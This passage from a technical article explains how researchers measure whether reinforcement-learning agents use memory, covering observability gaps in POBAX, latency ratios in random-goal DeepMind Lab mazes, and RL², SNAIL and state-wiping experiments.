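Total scores can hide such differences between agents. The networks GDN and MinGRU scored 0.469 and 0.471 when averaged over all the partially observable games. But GDN's Observability Gap was 0.090 smaller, and its Memory Bias was 0.091 more negative. It coped better with hidden information but was worse at playing the games, and the two effects cancelled out. On average, Memory Bias was negative for every network, so in these experiments adding a memory usually made an agent slightly worse when it didn't need one.

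Wang and colleagues also measured how strongly each past observation affected an agent's estimate of its future reward. In the fully observable games, only the current image should matter, but the first two thirds of an episode had a substantial influence in all the games and with all the memory networks. In the pole-balancing game, adding noise to one image could change the agent's action 100 steps later. Showing that an old observation affects an agent's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the agent remembers something useful.

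### Measuring the gap in POBAX

Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if agents with more information perform better on it than agents with less, when other things are roughly equal. Their collection, POBAX, contains only tasks that passed this test.

To apply the test, an experimenter trains three agents. The first has no memory and sees only the ordinary observations, and its score is the floor. The second receives the missing information directly, and its score is the ceiling. The third has memory and sees only the ordinary observations, and the experimenter checks where its score falls between the floor and the ceiling.

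Suppose, as an invented example, that the memoryless agent scores 20, the memory agent 50, and the agent shown the full state 90. The gap is 90 − 20 = 70 points. Memory recovers 50 − 20 = 30 of them, so the share it recovers is

(J_memory − J_floor) / (J_ceiling − J_floor) = 30/70 ≈ 43%

The other 40 points may be out of reach for any memory, or the agent may have failed to learn what to store.

The POBAX version of the T-maze keeps Bakker's rewards. Ignoring the usual discount for later rewards, an agent that guesses earns (4 − 0.1)/2 = 1.95 points on average, which is the floor. The ceiling is 4 points, earned by a perfect agent that can see the sign throughout. An agent that always remembers the sign also earns 4, recovering the full gap of 2.05 points.

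In POBAX's version of Battleship, four ships cover 14 squares of a 10 × 10 grid. The agent loses 1 point per shot and earns 100 for sinking all the ships. An agent that can see the ships needs 14 shots and scores 86. The program blocks repeated shots at the same square, so an agent firing at random needs an average of 14 × 101/15 ≈ 94 shots and scores about 6.

Memory alone can't close this whole 80-point gap, because a perfect record of past shots doesn't reveal where the remaining ships are. Tao and colleagues therefore distinguish full observability from "perfect memory", in which the agent sees a grid of all its past hits and misses. They calculated the Battleship ceiling as the average score of a player that makes the best possible use of that grid. This is a much fairer target for a memory agent than the 86 points available to an agent that can see the ships.

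Tao and colleagues ran two recurrent methods and a transformer 30 times each on every task. All three scored between the floor and the ceiling on the tasks in the collection. The researchers left out a third, larger maze because none of the three could learn it.

### Keeping other things equal

The calculation's reliability depends on how closely the agents match. Tao and colleagues kept general settings fixed within each task, since even the number of copies of the game run in parallel during training can change the scores. In one small maze, agents generally learned better with 256 copies than with 64, although the total number of training steps was the same.

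Tao and colleagues did not always give the floor and ceiling agents the same kind of network. In RockSample, a rover explores a grid and has to collect good rocks and avoid bad ones. Its sensor is always right about a rock at its own position, but only 75% accurate at the greatest distance. The ceiling agent sees the latest reading for every rock. Tao and colleagues gave it a recurrent network because a memoryless one learned less well, so part of the gap between the two agents may come from the network rather than the information they receive.

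RockSample's ceiling also leaves out some useful information, despite the name "perfect memory". An agent that stores three independent readings, each 75% accurate, and goes with the majority will be right 84% of the time, compared with 75% for an agent that sees only the latest reading. The ceiling agent has a recurrent network, so it can at least combine its readings, which a memoryless agent could not do.

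Wang and colleagues' scores show what can go wrong when the floor and ceiling come from a different network than the one being measured. With the MLP's partial-view score as the floor and its full-view score as the ceiling, the LRU recovers (0.67 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 94% of the gap at the easiest level of BattleShip and (0.44 + 0.20)/(0.88 + 0.20) = 59% in Navigator. Both figures look reasonable, but at the medium level of BattleShip, the MLP scored 0.11 with the partial view and 0.39 with the full view, while the LRU scored 0.64 with the partial view, so the formula gives (0.64 − 0.11)/(0.39 − 0.11) = 189%.

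An agent can't recover more information than was missing, so the excess must have another cause. The LRU also beat the MLP when both had the full view, scoring 0.56, and oddly it scored even higher when the markers disappeared. Memory probably accounts for much of its lead over the MLP in the partial version, but we can't determine how much from these scores.

### Tasks without a gap, and what a gap leaves unknown

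When the floor and ceiling are equal, memory cannot improve the score, and the formula divides by zero. A memory agent that scores higher than the others on such a task must have some other advantage, and an agent with excellent memory may score no higher than the rest.

A gap may be missing because the hidden information isn't needed or because the agents can't use it. AutoEncode is a memory task, yet the MLP scored 0.26 with the cards on the screen and 0.27 without them, both close to the score expected from guessing among four suits. These agents had not learned to reverse the sequence even when they could see it, so hiding it did not lower their score. A better training method might produce a gap in the same game, so memory improvability depends on the agents as well as the task.

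Even a large gap doesn't show what an agent remembered. To do well in the partial version of Navigator, an agent needs to know where the treasure and the TNT are, and which squares it can safely cross. The LRU's 59% could come from remembering the treasure well and the TNT badly, or from a vague memory of both. In Count Recall, much of the apparent benefit of memory at the Medium level could come from knowing the time.

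Partial hints would help separate these possibilities. An experimenter could leave the TNT visible and hide only the treasure, then do the reverse, and compare how much the memory agent gains in each case. Tao and colleagues suggest something similar for Battleship, where the display could reveal past hits but not misses. A single gap also doesn't show whether an agent can replace an outdated fact. Shchendrigin and colleagues say existing tests, including POPGym and POBAX, rarely examine this ability.

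## Mazes whose goal moves between episodes

Memoryless agents were hard to beat in POPGym's mazes, even though a maze looks like a natural test of memory. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues had already run into this problem in *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (2016), and they dealt with it by using random-goal mazes. The layout of these mazes is always the same, but the program puts the goal in a new place at the start of each episode. The program teleports the agent to a random starting point whenever it reaches the goal.

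### The mazes and the agents

The mazes run on DeepMind Lab, a 3D platform that the AI company DeepMind built on the *Quake III Arena* video game engine. The agent sees the maze in first person, as an 84 × 84 pixel colour image, and has eight actions for moving and turning. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. Apples worth 1 point and strawberries worth 2 encourage the agent to explore. Each episode has a fixed length, long enough for the agent to reach the goal several times.

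*DeepMind Lab* (Beattie, Leibo and colleagues, 2016) describes the best policy for each kind of maze on the platform. If the layout and the goal are both fixed, the agent should go straight to the goal, and training can store everything it needs in its weights. If only the layout is fixed, the agent should find the goal once and then use its knowledge of the layout to return from anywhere. Its weights can hold the layout, but its internal state has to hold the goal's position. If every episode has a new maze, the internal state has to hold both.

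Mirowski and colleagues used only fixed layouts. They used a small maze of 5 × 10 cells and a large one of 9 × 15, each with a fixed-goal and a random-goal version. Their fifth maze, the I-maze, has a central corridor and four arms. The agent starts in the corridor, and an alcove in one of the arms hides the goal.

None of these mazes requires the agent to store much. Specifying one of four arms takes 2 bits, and specifying a cell takes at most 5.6 bits in the small maze and 7.1 in the large one, compared with almost 21 bits for a full layout of the card game. The mazes are difficult because the agent also has to work out where it is after every teleport, from images that look alike in many places.

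Three of the agents are enough to follow the argument:

- The memoryless agent chooses its action from the current image alone.
- The LSTM agent receives the same images and adds an LSTM with 256 units.
- The depth agent has two LSTMs and also receives its own velocity, its last action and its last reward. During training it has to predict roughly how far away things are in the image, which gives it something to learn from at every step, even when rewards are rare.

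For each agent and maze, Mirowski and colleagues did 64 training runs with randomly chosen settings. They then tested the highest-scoring agent on 100 episodes.

### What a fixed goal shows

In the small maze with a fixed goal, the memoryless agent reached the goal in all 100 test episodes. Averaged over the best five training runs, it scored 79 points (83% of a professional game player's score), and the LSTM agent scored 98 (103%). Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the memoryless agent either followed the walls or reacted to each view using a policy stored in its weights. They therefore added the moving goals.

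In the large maze with a fixed goal, the LSTM agent scored 153 points and the memoryless agent scored 81. This doesn't show that the LSTM agent remembered the goal from earlier in the episode, because it took almost as long to reach the goal on later visits (14.9 seconds on average) as it did the first time (15.5 seconds). Its advantage may have come from tracking its own position better. A probe trained to read the agent's position from its network was right 80% of the time, compared with 56% for the memoryless agent. Remembering the last few views helps to tell similar corridors apart, but this is a much shorter kind of memory than the task was meant to test.

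### First and later finds

Mirowski and colleagues reported each agent's first and later times, and Dhiman and colleagues wrote the first-to-later latency ratio as a formula. If an agent reaches the goal N times in an episode, and τ_i is the time of the i-th visit, then

ratio = (N − 1)τ₁ / (τ_N − τ₁)

The N − 1 later finds take τ_N − τ₁ in total. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 24, 30, 40 and 48 seconds into an episode. Its first search took 24 seconds and the other three took 6, 10 and 8, so the ratio is (3 × 24)/(48 − 24) = 3. The ratio is undefined for an episode with fewer than two visits.

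The times below are for the best agent of each type, and the ratios divide the average first time by the average later time.

| Maze | Agent | First find | Later finds | Ratio | Episodes with goal found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-maze | Memoryless | 9.3 s | 9.0 s | 1.0 | 94 of 100 | 102 |
| I-maze | LSTM | 15.3 s | 3.2 s | 4.8 | 100 of 100 | 203 |
| I-maze | Depth | 8.8 s | 2.5 s | 3.5 | 100 of 100 | 269 |
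| Small, random goal | Memoryless | 11.0 s | 9.9 s | 1.1 | 88 of 100 | 64 |
| Small, random goal | LSTM | 11.1 s | 9.2 s | 1.2 | 85 of 100 | 66 |
| Small, random goal | Depth | 14.0 s | 7.1 s | 2.0 | 100 of 100 | 91 |
| Large, random goal | Memoryless | 27.3 s | 28.2 s | 1.0 | 93 of 100 | 77 |
| Large, random goal | LSTM | 21.5 s | 29.7 s | 0.7 | 74 of 100 | 51 |
| Large, random goal | Depth | 15.4 s | 15.0 s | 1.0 | 79 of 100 | 109 |

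The I-maze gives the clearest evidence of memory. The memoryless and LSTM agents received the same images and trained on rewards capped at 1 point, but only the LSTM agent got faster at reaching the goal after first finding it. This improvement can't be explained by agents stopping for fruit on the way to the first find and having less to collect afterwards, because that would have made the memoryless agent faster too.

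In the small maze, the depth agent halved its time to the goal. The LSTM agent improved little more than the memoryless one, so an internal state was not enough for a large improvement. It's hard to say what made the difference, because the depth agent had extra inputs, a second LSTM and an extra training task. It also trained on uncapped rewards, so it could learn that a goal is worth ten times as much as an apple.

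In the large maze, the depth agent scored 109 points and the memoryless agent 77, but neither returned to the goal noticeably faster than it had first found it. The depth agent's higher score therefore does not show that it remembered the goal.

Mirowski and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the maze's size. The training window, which covered 50 to 100 steps, may also have contributed. That is roughly three to seven seconds if the agent acted 15 times a second, as in Wayne and colleagues' tasks on the same platform. A return trip in the I-maze fits into that window, but a typical trip in the large maze does not, so training there could rarely connect a quick return with having stored the goal's position.

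Memory could also save less time in the large maze. The depth agent needed about 11 seconds to reach a fixed goal, whose position it knew from training. If the random-goal version is about as hard to cross, perfect memory would have cut the time from 15.4 seconds to about 11, a ratio of 1.4. In the small maze, the same calculation gives 14.0/5.4 = 2.6, so the depth agent's ratio of 2.0 is a good part of what was possible. These maximum ratios are rough because the layouts were comparable but not identical.

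The accuracy of the position probe is a poor guide to whether an agent knows where the goal is. In the large random-goal maze, which has 135 possible cells, the probe was 81.5% accurate for a version of the depth agent that also learned to recognise places it had visited, but that agent's ratio was 1.0. In the I-maze, the probe was less accurate for the depth agent than for the LSTM agent (62% against 88%), but the depth agent returned to the goal faster. Mirowski and colleagues think the maze's symmetry explains this. Diagonally opposite arms require the same sequence of turns, so an agent can do well without distinguishing one end from the other.

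### Averaging over easy and hard searches

Some goals are easier to reach than others, and averaging over easy and hard goals can produce a ratio well above 1 even if the agent has no memory. For example, a hypothetical memoryless agent might always need 5 seconds to reach the goal in one maze and 20 seconds in another, with 60 seconds to spend in each.

| | Easy maze | Hard maze | Both together |
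|---|---|---|---|
| Time per search | 5 s | 20 s | |
| Visits in 60 s | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Average first find | 5 s | 20 s | 25/2 = 12.5 s |
| Later finds | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| Average later find | 5 s | 20 s | 95/13 ≈ 7.3 s |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 1.7 |

The agent never gets faster in either maze, but the easy maze accounts for half of the first finds and 11 of the 13 later ones. Calculating the ratio within each maze gives the correct value of 1. The same distortion can occur in a single maze with random goals, because a goal near the centre is usually quicker to find than one in a far corner. Episodes in which the agent finds the goal only once, near the end, increase the distortion because they raise the average first time and add nothing to the average later time.

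Calculating a ratio for each episode avoids this, but averaging those ratios introduces another bias. Suppose a memoryless agent's two searches take 10 and 20 seconds, and either order is equally likely. The ratio is 0.5 half the time and 2 the other half, so the average is 1.25. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios instead gives zero, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.

Mirowski and colleagues averaged the times of all later finds, so the pooling problem may affect their figures. The memoryless agent's ratio is a check on this, because it should be 1 without distortion. It was between 0.97 and 1.11 in the three mazes, so the distortion was probably too small to explain ratios of 4.8 or 2.0, but it could easily explain the LSTM agent's 1.2 in the small maze.

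Comparing times between agents raises a similar problem. In the small random-goal maze, the depth agent took 14.0 seconds on average to find the goal for the first time, and the memoryless agent took 11.0. But the depth agent found the goal in every episode, while the memoryless agent failed in 12 of 100. Its average leaves out those 12 episodes, which were probably some of the hardest searches.

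In *Neuromorphic Navigation in Static and Dynamic Environments with Dual-Timescale Neuron-Astrocyte Memory*, Tsybina, Antonova and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that moves around a grid and observes only its own position. They added a short-term memory, modelled on brain cells called astrocytes, that discourages the agent from re-entering squares it has just visited. The share of goals it reached rose from 45.9% to 99.9%, and on the tasks it completed both with and without the memory, the typical route became 5.8 to 15 times shorter. Comparing routes only on these shared tasks avoided the bias of averaging over all of each agent's successes, which would have given the agent without the memory an easier set of tasks.

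This result also shows that the latency ratio can understate an agent's memory. Remembering where it has already looked helps an agent find the goal the first time, which makes τ₁ smaller and lowers the ratio. In the I-maze, the LSTM agent has a higher ratio than the depth agent (4.8 against 3.5) because its first search was slow, although the depth agent was faster on both first and later finds. A ratio clearly above the memoryless agent's is evidence of memory, but agents with higher ratios don't necessarily have better memories.

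### From one maze to a thousand

Mirowski and colleagues trained and tested their agents in the same layouts, so their results in the I-maze and the small maze show that an agent can remember a new goal in a place it knows well. Dhiman and colleagues asked whether the same kind of agent could do so in a maze it had never seen. They generated 1,100 mazes, kept 100 for testing, and trained a simplified version of Mirowski and colleagues' agent, which predicts depth and recognises earlier places but doesn't receive its velocity.

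They added a second measure, which compares the distance the agent travels with the shortest route:

distance inefficiency = (d₁ + … + d_{N−1}) / (p₁ + … + p_{N−1})

Here d_i is the distance the agent travels between its i-th visit to the goal and the next, and p_i is the approximate length of the shortest route to the goal from where it restarted. If the shortest routes for two return trips are 12 and 18 units long and the agent travels 15 and 30, the result is 45/30 = 1.5. The measure leaves out the first search because the agent can't be expected to know the way yet.

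The latency ratio doesn't show whether a return trip was good or merely less bad, and it depends on how far from the goal the agent restarts. Distance inefficiency corrects for both problems, but it doesn't measure memory on its own, because an agent that learned the goal's position in training can score a perfect 1. Dhiman and colleagues' five stages illustrate why the two measures need to be read together.

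| Start | Goal | Layout | Latency ratio | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Uninformative, expected near 1 | Near 1 |
| Random | Fixed | Fixed | Uninformative, expected near 1 | Near 1 |
| Fixed | Random | Fixed | Above 1 on average | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| Random | Random | Random | Near 1 | Large |

When the goal and layout were fixed, the agent took almost the shortest route from anywhere in the maze, which shows only that it had learned the way in training. When the goal moved but the layout stayed the same, the agent returned to the goal faster than it had first found it, although not by the shortest route, so it was evidently using something it had learned during the episode. When the layout varied too, the agent returned to the goal no faster than it had first found it.

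Dhiman and colleagues also tested the agent trained on 1,000 mazes on ten of those same mazes, and its ratio was again close to 1. An agent trained in just one of them did use the goal's position. Training on many mazes therefore seems never to have produced this ability, although Dhiman and colleagues describe the result on new mazes as a failure to transfer it.

In the 100 unseen mazes, the average reward rose when the number of training mazes increased from 10 to 100, then levelled off. The agent did not get better at remembering the mazes, so the rewards alone would have given a misleading impression of its memory. Dhiman and colleagues think that the agent learned a good general way of exploring and that 100 mazes offered enough variety for this.

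They also tested the agent on two very simple maps, each with a short and a long route to the goal, and it did no better than chance at picking the shorter one. On a square loop, it set off in whichever direction it was facing and took the shorter route 50.4% of the time (± 12.8). On the other map, where the agent reached the choice of routes whichever way it started, it took the shorter one 42.6% of the time (± 35.1).

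However, these maps may have been an unfair test. Dhiman and colleagues generated the training mazes with a depth-first search, which in its standard form produces mazes with only one route between any two points. If they used that form, their agent had never had to choose between a short route and a long one. The latency ratio in the 100 unseen mazes is better evidence, because those mazes were the kind the agent had trained on. The bias from averaging ratios also supports the conclusion there, since it would push a memoryless agent's result above 1.

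### Tests in new mazes that don't require memory

An unfamiliar layout alone does not make a maze a memory test. Dhiman and colleagues complain that earlier researchers who used new environments measured only how long agents took to find a goal, not whether they could find it again.

Recent work on robots shows that an agent can often reach its goal without remembering much. In *Beyond Specialization*, Jestel, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot that receives the direction and distance of the goal and the last three readings from its laser scanner. It reached the goal on 91.5% of new maps, with success rates of 99.1% on open maps with scattered obstacles and 76.7% in mazes. Adding a recurrent layer helped this robot, but giving it directions from a path planner helped more, raising its success rate from about 90% to 98.9%. Memory was still useful when a real robot was tested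 in a maze-like arena, where the recurrent version got out of a dead end that trapped the version without recurrence.

Other researchers have used DeepMind Lab with moving goals or new layouts for different purposes, so their results are easy to misread as evidence about memory. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025), the agent first learns to reach a reward in one corner of a fixed maze, and then the experimenters move the reward to another corner. Each episode ends when the agent reaches the reward, so it never has to find the same place twice in an episode. The experiment tests how well the agent adapts to a change over many episodes.

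In *Learning to Navigate in Mazes with Novel Layouts using Abstract Top-down Maps* (2024), agents navigate 20 unseen mazes, but they receive a map of each one and know where the goal is. The study scores them by success weighted by path length (SPL), a measure related to distance inefficiency. SPL divides the shortest distance by the distance travelled for each successful attempt and counts each failure as zero, so hard searches don't drop out of the average. However, because the agents have a map, they can score well without remembering the layout.

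### Agents that did learn to return

Dhiman and colleagues tested one family of agents with one training algorithm, so their negative result doesn't extend to recurrent agents in general. Mirowski and colleagues had expected their agents to struggle in procedurally generated mazes because an LSTM has limited memory capacity, and they recommended adding external memory. MERLIN, an agent with external memory, returned to goals faster in newly generated mazes.

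External memory was not essential, at least in small mazes. Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained an agent with an ordinary recurrent network on thousands of 10 × 10 grids with random obstacles. The agent saw only the 3 × 3 area around it. When it reached the goal, the program returned it to the start without resetting its internal state. In 10,000 unseen grids, it reached the goal 96% of the time. Its paths got shorter over repeated attempts, reaching an efficiency of 0.92, where 1 is the shortest possible path.

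Because the start never changes within a grid, the agent might remember a sequence of moves rather than the position of the goal. Random restarts, as in Mirowski and colleagues' mazes, would rule this out. But Li and Liu did show that the agent's improvement came from its internal state. The agent normally took about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they copied in the parts of the internal state associated with the best route, it took about 50, even if they scrambled the rest. When they scrambled those parts and kept the others, it took about 250 again.

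The grids are also much easier to perceive than DeepMind Lab's images, so it's unclear whether Dhiman and colleagues' agent failed because of its memory, its perception or its training. One way to test the role of perception would be to give the agent its exact position in the maze and check whether it then returned to the goal faster.

Agents can also show that they remember more than one place. *ForageWorld*, the environment in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), contains several patches of food. Recurrent agents explored widely at first, then took direct routes back to patches they had found, while agents without recurrence did much worse. Because the agents could choose among several patches, the experimenters could also examine how an agent's history with each patch affected its choice.

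Changing the goal after every visit tests memory of the layout. Ritter, Faulkner and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Task-Solving in Novel Environments*, did this in small neighbourhoods assembled from Google Street View photographs. The agent sees photographs of its current location and its destination, and each time it arrives it gets a new start and a new destination. Remembering the last goal helps little, so if the agent gets faster, it must have learned how the streets connect.

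Ritter and colleagues built an agent that stores every move it makes and repeatedly compares the stored moves to plan a route. In a city it had never visited, it reached an average of 28.7 goals per episode, compared with at most 14.5 for earlier agents with external memory, including MERLIN, and 10.0 for an LSTM agent. It needed fewer steps to reach each successive goal, and after 10 to 15 goals it was taking the shortest routes. Over the last third of an episode, it achieved 88% of the performance of a player that knew the whole map. Reporting both results combines the strengths of the latency ratio and distance inefficiency, because the falling number of steps shows that the agent learned during the episode and the comparison with the player that knew the map shows how much it still had to learn.

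They also used a stricter baseline than a memoryless agent. In a simpler game on a 4 × 4 grid of symbols, they calculated how well a player would do if it explored perfectly while looking for each goal but forgot everything once it found it. Earlier agents, some with external memory, matched this player but did not beat it. These agents had enough memory to search well, so they would have beaten a memoryless agent, and that result could have been mistaken for evidence that they remembered the map.

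## Second attempts at the same maze

In most of the mazes described so far, the agent has to find the goal again within one episode. Experimenters can also end the episode at the goal and start another in the same maze, as long as the agent keeps its internal state. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent agent this way in *RL²*. The name refers to reinforcement learning at two speeds. Slow training over many mazes sets the network's weights, and the trained network then learns about each new maze quickly by updating its internal state. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

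### Two episodes in one maze

The mazes run on ViZDoom, a research platform based on the video game *Doom*. Each maze has a randomly generated layout and a randomly placed target. The agent plays two episodes of up to 250 steps in each maze. It keeps its internal state between the two episodes and loses it before the next maze. At each step the network receives a 40 × 30 colour image, the agent's last action and reward, and a flag showing whether an episode has just ended.

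The agent earns 1 point for reaching the target, and loses 0.04 for each step and 0.001 for each wall it hits. If it takes more than 25 steps, its score is negative even when it reaches the target. Training maximises the total reward from both episodes, so the agent benefits from storing the target's position during the first. The best strategy is to search the maze efficiently in the first episode and take the shortest route to the target in the second.

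Duan and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 combinations of layout and target in small mazes of 5 × 5 cells and tested it on 1,000 others. They also tested it under two conditions it had not trained on: large mazes of 9 × 9 cells, with up to 1,000 steps per episode, and five episodes in a row.

### Shorter second paths

The step counts below are averages over successful episodes. The last column also includes failed episodes in the large mazes, counting each as the full 1,000 steps.

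| Episode | Small: steps | Small: success | Large: steps | Large: success | Large: steps with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.4 | 99.3% | 180.1 | 97.1% | 204 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 99.6% | 151.8 | 96.7% | 180 |
| 3 | 42.6 | 99.7% | 169.3 | 95.8% | 204 |
| 4 | 43.5 | 99.4% | 162.3 | 95.6% | 199 |
| 5 | 43.9 | 99.6% | 169.3 | 96.1% | 202 |

The second path was 25% shorter than the first in small mazes and 16% shorter in large ones. Duan and colleagues infer that the agent had learned to use information from earlier episodes.

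They also say that the agent maintained its performance in later episodes, apart from a small drop in success in the large mazes. That is fair for the small mazes, where the agent kept most of its gain. In the large mazes, almost all of the gain disappears from the third episode onwards when failures are included. The agent may have forgotten the target, or it may have done badly in a third episode because its training always stopped after two.

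The second path was as short as the first or shorter in 91.7% of small mazes and 71.4% of large ones. These figures are harder to interpret because they include ties. An agent with no memory would score a little over 50% if it acted partly at random. But if it started from the same place and always made the same choice in the same situation, it would repeat its first path exactly and score 100% without improving. The average lengths are therefore better evidence.

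Even in small mazes, the agent sometimes forgot where the target was and kept exploring in the second episode. Duan and colleagues expect better training algorithms to help. They had some evidence for this from a simpler task, in which the agent chooses repeatedly among 50 slot machines with unknown odds. When the network learned from reward, it scored 438.9 points, compared with 463.7 for a method mathematicians had designed for the problem. When it learned by copying that method's choices, it did as well as the method, so it had enough memory for the task. Duan and colleagues report no similar check for the mazes.

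The maze results also come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's random starting weights, so the results show what such an agent can learn but not how reliably.

### Attention-based agents

*A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) describes an agent called SNAIL and tests it on the same task. SNAIL uses attention to look up earlier steps directly and convolutions to summarise stretches of recent experience. The table shows the average number of steps to the target.

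| Agent | Small, first | Small, second | Large, first | Large, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 188.6 | 187.7 | 420.2 | 420.8 |
| LSTM | 52.4 | 39.1 | 180.1 | 150.6 |
| SNAIL | 50.3 | 34.8 | 140.5 | 105.9 |

The random agent, which serves as a control, got no faster in the second episode, so that episode was not easier in itself. SNAIL improved more than the LSTM agent, with first-to-later ratios of 1.4 and 1.3 compared with 1.3 and 1.2. SNAIL was also much faster on its first search of the large mazes, where attention may have helped it avoid places it had already checked.

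The comparison between the two agents is probably less controlled than it looks. Three of the four LSTM averages match Duan and colleagues' figures to the decimal and the fourth is close, so the averages may well come from the RL² agent, which has a GRU rather than an LSTM. If so, the two agents trained with different rewards, because SNAIL lost only 0.01 points per step, less than the RL² agent did.

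SNAIL's starting point stayed the same in both episodes so, like Li and Liu's agent, it may have remembered only a sequence of moves.

Other attention-based agents have made poor use of earlier attempts. Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, tested three agents in PointMaze, where the only reward is at the goal. They measured how much the areas an agent visited overlapped between consecutive episodes, with 1 meaning complete overlap. A transformer agent called TrMRL scored 1.000 and took an average of 373 steps per episode. Another, ECET, scored 0.935 and took 427. METTA, which clears its detailed memory at the start of each episode but keeps a short summary of every earlier episode, scored 0.792 and took 195.

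An agent that has found the goal should repeat a good route, so overlap is not always a fault. But TrMRL and ECET succeeded much less often than METTA, so they were probably repeating failed searches, much as an agent with no memory of its last attempt would. Najar and colleagues measured this after 1.5 million steps in the environment, and longer training might have helped the older agents.

### Repeated attempts in random grids

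Li and Liu used a similar design in their 10 × 10 grids, where the agent returns to the start with its memory intact whenever it reaches the goal. They trained the agent's network by a form of artificial evolution. In each generation they made 100,000 slightly altered copies of the network, tried them all in 200 new mazes, and moved the network's weights towards those of the best copies. They ranked the copies only by the length of each one's last successful path.

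This scoring affects how to interpret a faster return. Duan and colleagues' agent loses reward for every step of its first search, whereas a long first search doesn't reduce the reward of Li and Liu's agent unless it uses up time for later attempts. A large drop in path length from the first attempt to the last could therefore come partly from a needlessly long first search. Li and Liu say their agent settled on shorter, near-optimal paths over repeated attempts, but they don't give average lengths for first and later attempts, so we can't calculate a ratio to compare with RL²'s.

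They also give no figures for their comparisons with other networks, which makes those comparisons hard to assess. They say that their agent learned faster and performed better than agents without recurrence or without meta-reinforcement learning. They also say that networks with random weights, or without the gates that control what a GRU stores, rarely shortened their paths after exploring.

A follow-up provides better evidence that the internal state guides the agent. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) recorded what a trained agent observed along one route, then repeatedly fed these observations to the same network from 100,000 random internal states. Most of the resulting activity patterns were stable but produced the wrong moves for the route, and only some produced the right ones. Since the weights and observations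 were identical, the differences must have come from the internal state, so the agent was not just reacting to what it saw.

### Wiping the state between attempts

A more direct test compares the same trained agent's later attempts with and without its memory of the earlier ones. To remove the memory, the experimenter resets the agent's internal state to its starting value after every attempt. If the agent then stops improving across attempts, its improvement depended on what it had carried over.

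Neither Duan and colleagues nor Li and Liu report this comparison. Duan and colleagues tried networks that reset part of their state at each episode and found no improvement, but these were different designs, not the same trained agent with its memory removed. Li and Liu describe a control run in which they set the state to zero, as a reference for experiments in which they copied in the state of a successful agent. Those experiments come close to the missing comparison because they also keep the weights fixed and change only the state. But they show that a good state helps when an experimenter supplies it, not how much the agent gains from the state it built up itself.

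Wiping the state isolates memory better than comparing a recurrent agent with a memoryless one. Two different networks may differ in how well they recognise walls, search corridors or learn from reward, and any of these could change their path lengths. Using one trained agent keeps these abilities the same. The blank state is also familiar to the agent, because it starts every new maze that way. This avoids a problem with Wijmans and colleagues' ablation, where an agent trained with a full memory was then run with a very short one.

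We can roughly predict the result of this test in Duan and colleagues' mazes. An agent whose memory was wiped would begin its second episode as it began its first, with the same weights and in the same maze. If the program chooses the starting point the same way in both episodes, the agent should again take about 52.4 steps in the small mazes. The agent that kept its memory took 39.1 steps in its second episode, so the first episode already provides most of the missing control.

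The wiped-state test can't show which information helped. The agent might, for example, move more decisively in a second episode because its state indicates that it is the second. An experimenter could check this by starting the second attempt with the agent's state from a different maze, which would still indicate a second attempt but hold the wrong layout and target. If the agent were just as fast as with the state from the same maze, its improvement would not come from remembering the maze.

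Wiping an agent's memory between attempts is more informative when the goal changes, because later goals may be easier or harder to reach than the first. *GOAT-Bench* (2024) compares results with and without wiping on a task of this kind, and *NavHarness* (2026) does so for a language-model agent. In each GOAT-Bench episode, the agent has to find 5 to 10 objects, one after another, in an unfamiliar simulated house. The researchers tested a recurrent agent trained by reinforcement learning and one that builds a map and stores views of the objects it passes, then tested both again with their memory wiped after every object. SPL, which combines success with path efficiency, is out of 100 here.

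| Agent and measure | First object | Late in the episode | Average, memory kept | Average, memory wiped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, success | 10.6% | 20.0% | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Recurrent, SPL | 5.6 | 10.6 | 9.4 | 9.0 |
| Map-building, SPL | 12.4 | 18.4 | 17.6 | 9.4 |

The recurrent agent's success rate nearly doubled over an episode, but remembering the house can't explain all of the improvement. Wiping the agent's memory between searches made little difference. Both versions start with a blank state, so the wiped agent should also find the first object about 10.6% of the time. It averaged 14.9% overall, so it must have done better on later objects even though it remembered nothing from the earlier searches. It isn't clear why. The researchers also saw the recurrent agent keep exploring when they asked for an object it had already seen.

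Wiping the map-building agent's memory cut its SPL almost in half and lowered its success rate from 26.4% to 21.2%, even though that rate had not risen over the course of an episode. Measuring only improvement from one object to the next would have missed this benefit of memory and overestimated how much memory helped the recurrent agent.

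## Teleporting goal-finding in newly generated mazes

In the hardest of Dhiman and colleagues' five stages, the layout, the goal and the starting points were all new, and their agent returned to the goal no faster than it had first found it. Wayne and colleagues tested agents under the same conditions, and one, MERLIN, did return faster. In their tasks, an agent can reach the goal dozens of times in one episode, so they could track its speed from visit to visit.

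They compared three of the agents from the card game: RL-LSTM, RL-MEM, and MERLIN. RL-MEM adds an external memory trained by reward alone, while MERLIN learns what to store through prediction.

### One 90-second episode

At the start of an episode, the program places three to five rooms at random in an arena of 11 × 11 units and joins some of them with corridors. It then puts a visible goal object in one of the rooms, where walls hide it from most of the maze.

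The agent starts in a random room and has 90 seconds, or 1,350 steps at 15 actions a second. The external memories of MERLIN and RL-MEM have 1,350 rows, so they can record every step. When the agent reaches the goal, it earns 10 points and teleports to a random room. The goal, rooms and corridors stay where they are until the 90 seconds run out.

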